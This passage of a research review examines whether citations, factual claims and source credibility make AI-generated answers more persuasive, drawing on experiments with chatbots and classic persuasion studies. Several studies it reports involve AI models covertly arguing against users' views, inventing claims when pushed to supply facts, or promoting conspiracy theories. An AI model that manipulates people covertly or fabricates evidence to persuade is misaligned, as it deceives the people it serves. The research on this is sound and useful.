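An AI summary can evidently change attitudes without citing anything. In the sample page that Xu and colleagues reproduce, the summary has short paragraphs with headings but no citations, so citations probably played no part in its effect. The search results below it have invented web addresses, which the researchers used to keep real websites' reputations from affecting the outcome. The control group saw those addresses too, so they can't explain the difference between the groups.

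Placement also affected attitudes. A harm summary at the top of the page shifted them by 0.17 standard deviations more than the same summary in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.10 and not significant by itself. Placement didn't significantly affect intentions or policy support. The effect on attitudes counts against the view that only content matters, because the wording was the same in both positions.

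Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who said they were less familiar with the topic, which fits the idea that existing knowledge and beliefs limit persuasion. They also changed attitudes more among people with greater trust in AI. The effect of harm summaries on attitudes did not vary significantly with either familiarity or trust. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page, so the summaries could have influenced the answers. Adjusting for hovering or reading time in He and Liu's experiment has the same problem.

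### Factual claims and attitude change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults to find out which kinds of content persuade people. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with that position on a 100-point scale and compared it with agreement in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

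They also randomly assigned the models to different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved agreement by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models given only a basic instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

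Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is very uncertain. The number of claims was also not randomly assigned, so other features of fact-heavy conversations could explain part of the link. For example, a model that focuses on evidence may also organize its arguments better.

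When models made more claims, they also made more errors. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. The researchers' AI fact-checker rated 62% of its claims as accurate with that instruction, down from 78% without it. The researchers estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of settings would move agreement by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system.

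False claims may be a by-product of this strategy rather than the reason it works. David Rand, a senior author of the research, suspects that a chatbot pushed to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

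These results show that content matters, but they don't show that readers weigh it carefully. As in Chaiken's early experiment, the number of claims could be acting as a cue, since 25 claims may impress a reader who hasn't evaluated any of them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary the quality of the claims as well as their number.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much facts matter by telling some chatbots not to use them. The chatbots argued for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada, conversations with an ordinary chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, increased the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was only 2.5 points.

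The instruction didn't significantly change the effect on voting for Mark Carney, Poilievre's Liberal opponent, or for either candidate in Poland. However, vote choice is an imprecise measure of persuasion, because someone can come to like a candidate more without switching their vote. According to Waldron, removing facts made the chatbots far less persuasive overall.

Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction about facts and evidence on newer models that argued about immigration and the minimum wage. Across two experiments with 19,145 participants, the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT considerably less persuasive. In the first experiment, it reduced GPT-4.1's average effect from about 17 percentage points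 to 13. The instruction may add little for newer models because they already use plenty of facts, but that wouldn't explain why GPT became less persuasive.

Comparisons with human persuaders also suggest that quantity matters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than opponents such as professional canvassers and champion debaters. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI system only when it had to write at human speed and keep its messages as short as theirs.

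### Learning, attitudes and action

If facts change minds because people learn from them, learning and persuasion should rise together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern for attitudes but not for behaviour. AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament. Participants rated their support for the petition and how much they had learned from the conversation, and could sign it on a separate website.

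The first experiment had 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. In combinations where participants reported learning more, their support for the petition rose more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing the petition was −0.15. A second experiment with eight persuasion strategies gave similar correlations, 0.85 for support and −0.16 for signing.

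An instruction to use facts about the issue had different effects on support for the petition and on signing it. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it increased signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, it was the least effective of the eight strategies for signing, with an increase of 16 points. The most effective strategy combined all the others and increased signing by 24 points.

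The correlations compare groups, so they don't show that the individuals who learned most also changed their minds. Participants also rated their own learning, and they may say they learned a lot from a conversation because it convinced them. With only 15 groups, the true correlation between learning and signing could be from about −0.6 to 0.4. That range rules out a link as strong as the one for attitudes, but not a modest one.

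Citations, or anything else that makes readers feel better informed, might therefore also make an answer more persuasive. He and Liu's estimates for self-rated knowledge gain and agreement change don't show this pattern, but their measure of agreement could have missed persuasion.

### Slanted answers in everyday use

Participants in most persuasion experiments talk about one political issue because researchers pay them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

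Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert arguments may have had little chance to persuade people, because most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The arguments may also have been shorter or easier to ignore than a conversation devoted to the issue. The comparison between the groups can't separate these explanations.

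A reader who asks an AI system about universal health care has chosen the topic, so she will read about it, but the system usually has no instruction to change her mind. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models that were explicitly instructed to argue for a side persuaded people, but merely informative conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate for the informative conversations was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had specified in advance as being of interest.

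The large effects in persuasion experiments may therefore be weak evidence of how ordinary, balanced answers affect readers. If the text of such an answer barely changes readers' attitudes, even a small effect of citations could matter as much as the content.

A one-sided answer can still persuade without a conversation. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages changed attitudes on polarized policies such as a ban on assault weapons. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages, but the messages had an effect of about 7 points. A short slanted answer might therefore still shift readers' views noticeably.

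### How prior beliefs limit persuasion

Arguments can shift the views of people who start out disagreeing with them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position. Opponents had more room to move, since someone who already rates their agreement at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

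Adapting arguments to people's existing views also added little. Giving the models personal information, such as the participant's initial attitude and reasons for it, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. Similarly, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customized messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

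Prior beliefs still largely determine what people believe after reading an answer. On a 100-point agreement scale, a reader who moves from 20 to 35 still disagrees with the position, while one who starts at 80 agrees without moving at all. Prior beliefs can therefore explain most of the difference between readers' final views even if the answer explains most of the change in each reader's view. The effect of prior beliefs also depends on the outcome measured. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did.

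Beliefs about who is speaking have had mixed effects. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by about 10 points out of 100, with no significant difference between those labelled as AI-written and those labelled as human-written. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no evidence that AI was less persuasive when presented as an expert who was implied to be human, and attributes the AI's persuasiveness to the facts and evidence it supplied.

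However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that people's impressions of an AI system can weaken its influence. All three studies concern the speaker rather than the cited sources, but readers could react similarly to a source they consider partisan. An answer that cites such a source might then persuade less than the same answer without the citation.

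### What experiments on content leave open

The persuasion experiments varied the content of a message, the instructions used to produce it, or what people believed about its author. They didn't compare the same text with and without citations, so they don't show how citations affect persuasion.

Comparing effect sizes across studies can't settle the question either, because often one study tests a whole message and another tests a single feature of a message. Xu and colleagues found that adding an entire one-sided summary had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Li and Aral found that adding references to an answer participants would have read anyway had an effect of 0.07 on trust. We would expect the first effect to be larger even if citations were very useful.

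An instruction to use more facts is a fairer comparison with adding citations, since both change an existing message. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this instruction added about 2.3 points to the effect of the basic instruction. If agreement scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, this is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, less than O'Keefe's average effect of 0.15 for naming sources in human messages. The studies differ too much to rank the two effects precisely, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that improving an answer's content always matters more than citing its sources.

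Experiments that tested whether facts make chatbots more persuasive may also have changed how often the chatbots named sources. A chatbot that argues from evidence can name the statistics office or university that produced it, but a chatbot told to avoid facts and evidence would have little occasion to do so. Some of the persuasion that researchers attribute to facts could therefore come from the sources named alongside them.

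To separate the effects of factual claims and citations, researchers could write answers with few or many claims and randomly show each version with or without visible citations. Measuring readers' attitudes before and after would show the effect of each, and whether the effect of citations depends on the number of claims.

### How dense claims and citations could reinforce each other

A reader can't judge 25 factual claims from her own knowledge, and she probably won't look them all up. Visible citations could give her a reason to accept the claims anyway. If so, citations would have little effect in an answer that makes few claims and more in one that makes many.

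Suppose each claim moves agreement by 0.3 points, the average in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and a citation makes a claim 20% more effective, a figure invented for illustration. Citations would then add 0.3 points to the effect of an answer with five claims and 1.5 points to that of an answer with 25. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for people's first ratings, an experiment would need about 2,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point difference, and about 70,000 per group for the 0.3-point difference. Experiments with very short answers, like the three-sentence ones that Ding and colleagues used, would therefore be poorly suited to detecting an effect of citations on attitudes.

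In everyday use, the number of claims and the number of citations are hard to separate because an answer with more claims has more sentences that need citations. In He and Liu's study, participants who saw more citations probably also read more factual claims, so a link between citation count and knowledge gain could reflect what the answers said rather than how well sourced they looked.

Citations could also make a dense answer less convincing to readers who check them. At GPT-4o's accuracy rate when instructed to use facts, an answer with 25 claims would contain nine or ten inaccurate ones. A reader who checked two claims at random and could recognize an error would have about a 62% chance of finding at least one. At the higher accuracy rate of 78%, the chance would be about 39%. Citations might therefore make the answer more persuasive to most readers, who don't check them, but less persuasive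 to the few who do.

A requirement to cite sources might also change what an AI says. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about them. The models could increase belief as well as reduce it, but they became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to provide only accurate information.

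An AI system that has to find a supporting page for every claim might similarly drop the claims it can't support. Its answers might then contain fewer claims and be less persuasive, even if each remaining claim were more convincing. Li and Aral couldn't have detected this effect because they compared the same text with and without references. To detect it, researchers would have to compare answers a system wrote when it had to cite sources with answers it wrote when it didn't.

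## Whether trust in an answer turns into agreement with it

Experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral show that citations can make people trust an AI answer more. On a contested issue, this matters most if people who trust an answer more also come to agree with it. People who think citations persuade regardless of quality expect this to happen. Those who think content and prior beliefs matter more expect a reader to accept the answer's figures but keep her opinion, or to trust the answer because it matched what she already believed.

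Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1950s by showing people the same message under different authors' names. Credible authors change more minds on average, but the effect is moderate, often fades within weeks and can reverse.

### From citation to trust to agreement

Suppose Dana reads an answer that argues for universal health care. The citations make her trust its figures more, so she gives its arguments more weight, and her agreement rises from 4 to 5. Trust is then a mediator, meaning that the citations affect her agreement through it. This indirect effect equals the effect of citations on trust multiplied by the effect of trust on agreement.

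A small experiment that finds no change in agreement is almost no evidence against the idea that citations raise trust and trust raises agreement. If citations raise trust by 0.2 standard deviations, about what Ding and colleagues found for five citations, and each standard deviation of trust raises agreement by 0.2, the indirect effect on agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An experiment needs about 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.04)² = 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With the effect on trust that Li and Aral found, 0.07, the indirect effect is 0.014 and the experiment needs about 80,000 people per group. He and Liu had about 79 people per group.

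For trust to turn into agreement, the answer also has to take a side. If it presents both sides fairly, trusting it more gives Dana no reason to move toward either one. Greater trust might pull firm supporters and firm opponents towards the middle, but those shifts would cancel out in the average. Citations could therefore raise trust in a balanced answer and leave average agreement unchanged, even if trust strongly affects what people believe.

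Citations may also affect agreement without changing trust in the answer. As O'Keefe suggested for human speakers, a source may make one argument more believable, and a poor source could make it less so. Such effects could add to the 0.04 or cancel it, so measuring agreement alone can't show how much trust contributed.

### Why trust and agreement go together anyway

Researchers need far fewer participants if they test the two links separately. They can detect an effect of 0.2 on trust with about 390 people per group, and a correlation of 0.2 between trust and agreement with about 200 people in total. They could therefore report a significant indirect effect with 800 people, but would need 19,600 to detect the same effect on agreement directly.

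But this shortcut treats a correlation as an effect. Researchers can randomly assign whether an answer has citations, but not how much each reader trusts it. Trust and agreement would correlate even if neither affected the other, because people trust what they already believe. In the experiment with partisan versions of ChatGPT, readers gave higher trust ratings to answers that matched their politics. People may judge sources the same way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites research by Fragale and Heath (2004) finding that people are more likely to think a message came from a credible source if it fits their strong beliefs.

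Suppose prior support for universal health care correlates at 0.5 with trust in a favourable answer and at 0.8 with agreement afterwards. Trust and agreement will then correlate at 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8) even if trust has no effect on agreement. Multiplying that correlation by a citation effect of 0.2 on trust gives a spurious indirect effect of 0.08, twice the one above.

Adjusting for readers' prior opinions helps, but a single survey question measures an opinion imperfectly. If 30% of the variation in responses to that question is noise, a false link of about 0.15 between trust and agreement remains after the adjustment, nearly as large as the 0.2 in the example.

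Persuasion can also increase trust. A reader who is won over by an answer's arguments may rate it as more trustworthy for that reason. Xu and colleagues measured trust in AI after people had read the answer, so they cannot rule this out. A better test is to show everyone the same message, randomly vary who appears to have written it, and then measure their opinions.

### The same article under two names

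In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this with history students at Yale. Each student read four articles on current controversies, such as whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription and whether a practical atomic submarine was possible yet. Each article named its source at the end. For the submarine article, some copies named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, and others named the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

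The main analysis covers 61 students who gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Opinions moved towards an article's position in 23.0% of cases when it came from a source that students generally trusted, compared with 6.6% when they distrusted the source. Both figures are net of cases that moved the other way. The gap varied by topic. For submarines, the figures were 36% for the trusted source and zero for the distrusted one, but for the future of cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive.

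Trusting the source made no significant difference to how much students learned. They answered 84.0% of factual quiz questions correctly when they trusted the source and 81.5% when they distrusted it. So credibility can affect persuasion without affecting tested knowledge, at least when everyone reads the whole article.

The students' judgements of the articles show how closely trust follows prior belief. Hovland and Weiss asked whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion:

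| Students who considered the conclusion justified | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Already agreed with it | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| Disagreed or didn't know | 50.0% | 36.7% |

Readers' prior opinions affected this judgement about as much as the source named at the end did. If Hovland and Weiss had only correlated these ratings with final opinions, they would have found a strong link but learned little about its cause.

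Hovland and Weiss's experiment didn't include articles without a named source, so it can't show whether naming Oppenheimer made an article more persuasive or naming *Pravda* made it less so. They thought the difference came mainly from readers rejecting sources they distrusted. If they were right, citing a respected source may be little more persuasive than citing none, while citing a disreputable one may be noticeably less persuasive once readers recognize it.

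Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 54 datasets from experiments comparing credible with non-credible sources. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, attitudes immediately after the message differed by an average of 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model.

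These figures allow a rough check on the 0.2 assumed above for the link from trust to agreement. If the Yale credibility ratings follow a bell curve, the two sources for each topic were about 1.8 to 3.8 standard deviations apart. Assuming a typical gap of two to three in these experiments, an attitude effect of 0.4 means that each standard deviation of credibility moves attitudes by about 0.13 to 0.2. The assumed value is therefore plausible but slightly high.

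Kumkale and colleagues also found that people who thought less about a message relied more on its source only if they had no prior attitude and couldn't easily form one from the message, for example because they knew little about the subject and heard the message once. In those cases, the effect of credibility also faded quickly. On issues such as gun control and abortion, where the researchers assumed that people had prior attitudes, a lack of ability or motivation to think didn't make credibility matter more. An inattentive reader who already has an opinion on universal health care may fall back on that opinion and ignore the source's reputation.

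### Effects that fade and effects that grow

Four weeks after the Yale students read the articles, the advantage of trusted sources had disappeared. Agreement had fallen among students who read an article from a trusted source and risen among those who read one from a distrusted source. Compared with opinions before reading, the net shift toward agreement was now about 12% of cases for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones.

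The delayed rise in agreement with distrusted sources is called the sleeper effect. Dana might read a persuasive case against universal coverage, notice that an insurance lobby wrote it, and dismiss it. Weeks later, she might remember the argument but no longer connect it with the lobby, and become more sympathetic to it.

After four weeks, more than half of the Yale students could still name the distrusted sources, which counted against researchers' first explanation, that people forget the source. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that the argument and its source become separated in memory, so that a person can recall the source when asked but no longer thinks of it when she considers the issue. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues later proposed that the effects of the message and the source decay at different speeds. In their 17 experiments, the sleeper effect mostly appeared when people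 learned about the source after reading the message.

Reviewers in the 1970s considered the sleeper effect so unreliable that some recommended giving up on it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the experiments and found a real but small effect. Among people given a reason to discount a message, persuasion rose over time by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.15. These groups averaged only 27 people, which explains why individual experiments disagreed. A change would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for a group that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even with repeated measurements of the same people.

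The increase was larger when the arguments and the reason for doubt both had a strong initial impact, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after it. These conditions could all occur with an AI answer, for example when an interested reader finishes a well-argued answer, then scrolls down and finds that its main source is a lobby group. An experiment that measured her attitude immediately would underestimate how much the answer eventually persuades her.

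Good sources can also have a delayed effect. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, by Albarracín and colleagues (2017), reports three experiments in which weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive over time when people focused on the source instead of the arguments. The researchers suggest that people later rebuild their opinion mainly from what they remember about the source. If Dana looks mostly at an impressive row of source cards beside a poor answer, she may later remember that respected institutions supported universal coverage and forget how weak the arguments were.

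The delays in this research averaged about two weeks, but the citation experiments described so far measured trust or agreement in the same session. A citation's effect on opinions might be larger or smaller a month later, and results on trust cannot show which.

### When a credible source persuades less

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and found that more credible sources were generally more persuasive. But in experiments that also varied other factors, most often features of the message or of the person receiving it, higher credibility sometimes made a source less persuasive.

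High credibility can be a liability when readers already agree. In *The Persuasive Effect of Source Credibility* (1978), Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt found that a moderately credible source won more support than a highly credible one from people who already favoured the proposal. They attributed this to the thoughts people have while reading. Supporters can leave the argument to a highly credible source, but when the source seems less qualified, they think of their own arguments, which strengthen their opinion.

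This explanation works only if the reader knows the source while she is thinking about the message. Citing a leading medical journal before or beside a claim might therefore strengthen supporters' views less than citing a local newspaper would. A list of sources at the end of the answer should have less of this effect, because supporters will have already thought about the claim when they reach it.

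The other liability is the confidence effect that Petty and Briñol describe, in which learning that a weak message came from a credible source makes readers surer of their objections to it. Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) demonstrated this in two experiments in *When credibility attacks*. People given weak arguments had less favourable attitudes if they then learned that the source was highly credible than if they learned it was less credible.

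A reader who finds flaws in an argument and then learns that a leading expert made it can conclude that even an expert has no better case to offer. However, on a contested issue such as universal coverage, an opponent might also become surer of her objections because she is glad to learn that a poor argument came from a poor source.

If these results extend from authors to cited sources, they predict different effects for different positions:

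| Position of the citation | Respected source, reader already agrees | Respected source, weak arguments | Distrusted source, strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the claim | Strengthens agreement less than a moderately credible source would | No reversal predicted, and the source may help | Lowers agreement, with little recovery later |
| Beside the claim | Same, if she notices the source as she reads | Depends on whether she reads the source or the claim first | Depends on which she reads first |
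| After the answer | Little effect on thoughts she has already had | Makes the answer less persuasive than a poor source would | Lowers agreement at first, with some recovery over the following weeks |

A numbered marker comes right after a claim but doesn't name the source, so it doesn't fit neatly into any row. The reader may learn the name much later or not at all. A source card beside the text can also act as an "after" citation if she finishes the answer before looking at it.

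The overall effect of citations could also be close to zero because they make some answers more persuasive and others less. If a list of respected sources raised agreement by 0.1 standard deviations when the arguments were strong and lowered it by the same amount when they were weak, an experiment with equal numbers of strong and weak answers would find no average effect.

### Warnings that an AI system is biased

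Recent experiments on credibility have used an AI system as the speaker. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply of good affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had three exchanges with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

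Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. One gave no information. Another cautioned that AI systems can be biased, without specifying a direction. A third warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed. The last added facts about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, along with a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

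With no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general caution had almost no effect. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely reversed their opinion, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning.

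So beliefs about the speaker can change how much people agree with an answer, even when the AI system's instructions stay the same. Yet a warning designed to make the system look like a political opponent removed only 28% of the change in people's beliefs. That figure may be too low, because DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just endorsed a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a milder response the second time without any conversation. If that accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20-point change, the warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90 points, or 38%.

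The warnings seem to have worked more by giving people a reason to resist the AI system's arguments than by letting them skip those arguments. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, according to a language model that compared transcripts of the conversations, and there was little sign that they were more dismissive. If they had used the system's bias as a reason to ignore it, they would probably have written less or brushed its arguments aside.

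Trust in AI doesn't explain the result well. The stronger warning lowered people's general trust in chatbots as sources of reliable information by 0.10 standard deviations, but left agreement with the mistaken belief 0.22 higher than it would otherwise have been. For trust to account for that whole difference, each standard deviation of trust would have to change agreement by about 2.2, many times the figure from the classic experiments. The comparison is loose because general trust in chatbots isn't the same as trust in one conversation. Still, Dana could consider an AI system well informed and resist it because she thinks it favors the other side.

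### Labels that say an AI system is speaking

Warnings of partisan bias reduced persuasion, but labels that only identify the speaker as an AI have had little effect. In the experiment on labelled policy messages mentioned earlier, people who knew that AI had written a message changed their views as much as people who thought a human had.

Conversations about conspiracy theories gave a similar result. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which 955 people discussed a doubtful belief with GPT-4o. Their confidence fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale for conspiracy theories and about 6 for other unsupported beliefs. The drops were similar whether the researchers told people they were talking to an AI or to an "expert", and whether or not GPT-4o used a conversational tone.

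Many participants may not have believed the label. Only 45% of the "expert" group later described the speaker as human, and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. If believing the speaker was human had increased persuasion by 3 points, the groups would have differed by at most about 1.4 points, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect. Boissin also cautions that the source of a message may affect persuasion in other settings.

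In an experiment reported in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), all participants talked to ChatGPT about a false or unsupported political belief. Some thought they were talking to a human expert, some thought they were talking to an ordinary person, and some knew it was ChatGPT. Participants changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human expert. Knowing that it was ChatGPT neither increased nor reduced the change. Overall, 29% of participants switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one.

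People may sometimes prefer to hear opposing views from an AI system. In four preregistered experiments with 2,061 participants, people who received a message against their own position on a potentially polarizing issue considered an AI source less biased, more informative, and less intent on persuading them than a human source. They were also more receptive to the message when it came from AI. This means they were more willing to consider the opposing view, not that they adopted it, and the evidence that attitudes changed was only preliminary.

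### How the results fit together

People can't tell which political side a speaker favors just from knowing that it is an AI system. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, most participants who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. An "AI" label would change such people's expectations little, while a warning about partisan training data would give them a reason to resist. The experiment supports this explanation, because a warning that AI can be biased had no effect, but a warning that it was biased against the participant's own party did.

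This would also explain why people were more open to opposing views from AI. They expect a human who argues against them to have an agenda, and many don't yet expect that of a chatbot. If so, AI's advantage could disappear as AI systems become part of partisan conflict. Both partisan warnings made Democrats and Republicans more likely to consider ChatGPT biased against them.

The number of arguments also matters. It was what influenced involved readers in Chaiken's experiment, and a conversation about one person's belief gives her many specific points to consider, so a bland label would make little difference. However, the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study reduced persuasion even though participants also received tailored arguments. Involved readers may ignore source information that seems irrelevant to whether the arguments are sound, such as likeability, but use information that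 seems relevant, such as a motive to mislead them.

Sample size could explain some of the remaining disagreement. If the label had reduced the 12-point effect by 28%, as the partisan warning did, the difference would have been about 3.4 points. If changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing two halves of a sample of 955 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.6 points. So a reduction that large would have been near the limit of what Boissin's team could reliably detect, even if every participant had believed the label.

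### The speaker and the cited source

None of these AI experiments varied a cited source. Readers' beliefs about the system affect how they judge every sentence it produces, while a citation usually supports one claim. If Dana distrusts one cited source, she can reject the figure it supports and accept the rest of the answer, but if she thinks the system is biased, she may doubt its choice of facts as well as their accuracy.

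The classic experiments also varied a message's author, not a source cited in it. If an AI answer cited Oppenheimer, Dana would have to believe both that he knew his subject and that the answer represented him fairly.

Good citations could therefore compensate for distrust of the speaker. A conservative who thinks ChatGPT leans left might accept a figure from a conservative think tank because the think tank has no reason to help the other side. But if he suspects the system of picking sources to suit its argument, even respectable ones may not reassure him. O'Keefe found that less credible human speakers gained no more than others from naming their sources, although few studies tested this. That is a reason to doubt that citations compensate much for distrust.

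Researchers could test whether citations reduce the effect of a warning about partisan bias. Some participants would see the warning and others wouldn't. Within each group, half would receive answers citing sources their own party respects, and half would receive the same answers without citations. The warning's effect is about 0.22 standard deviations. If citations removed it completely, an experiment with around 650 people in each of the four groups would probably detect the change. If they removed a third of it, the experiment would need about 5,800 people per group.

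## Which sources are cited and whether they support the claims

Readers may respond differently to the same answer depending on whether it cites Fox News or *The Guardian*. They might also trust an answer less if they knew a cited page didn't support it. People who think citations convince readers whatever their quality expect neither the choice of source nor its support for the claim to matter much, because few readers look closely. If citations help readers check and learn, both should matter. People who emphasize prior beliefs expect readers to notice a source's politics, but mainly as a reason to keep their existing opinion.

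Readers can identify a source much more easily than they can check whether it supports a claim. An opened source card shows the outlet's name, but they have to read the page to find out whether it backs up the sentence that cites it.

### Credibility labels on headlines

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, compared credibility signals from an institution and an AI system. They asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw the headlines alone. A second group also saw labels from Ground News, a service that shows how much of a story's coverage comes from the left, centre and right. A third saw the same labels with the political leanings reversed, and a fourth saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, such as "accurate" or "unverified".

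The Ground News label made headlines seem more accurate to participants when the headlines matched their politics, but had much less effect otherwise. Reversing the labels weakened or reversed this pattern, so participants were reacting to the label as well as the headline. ChatGPT's verdicts affected political groups more evenly.

Despite the paper's title, Ground News raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT on average. Participants' reactions to ChatGPT's verdicts also depended partly on whether the headline suited their political side. Some of the tests treat one person's ratings as independent of each other, a weakness shared by the analysis by Ding and colleagues.

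The two signals also contain different information. Ground News shows readers which side is covering a story, which gives partisans a reason to doubt it. ChatGPT's label indicated whether the headline was accurate. An institution that gave equally plain verdicts might have done as well as ChatGPT. The experiment used labels on headlines, not citations in AI answers, and measured perceived accuracy, which is closer to trust than to agreement.

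### Partisan outlets in AI fact-checks

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Citations appeared as blue badges for left-leaning sources and red badges for right-leaning ones. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated their trust again.

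Trust in true headlines rose by about one point when the chatbot correctly called them true, and trust in false headlines fell by about 0.8 points when it correctly called them false. The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, the one that matched a participant's politics raised trust in true headlines slightly more. A randomly chosen rating change from the matching chatbot would be larger than one from the other chatbot only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. The perceived political distance between participant and chatbot had no detectable effect for false headlines.

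The chatbot's politics mattered more when a true headline was far from the participant's own politics. Participants placed themselves and the chatbot on a seven-point political scale, and the researchers placed each headline on it. In the first experiment's regression, each extra step on the scale between participant and chatbot changed the gain in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × the distance between participant and headline. For a headline four steps away, this is a loss of about 0.1 points per step, so a chatbot three steps further away would remove about a third of the usual gain. The second experiment didn't reproduce this result, but it was a poor test because participants chose their own chatbot and mostly picked one that shared their politics.

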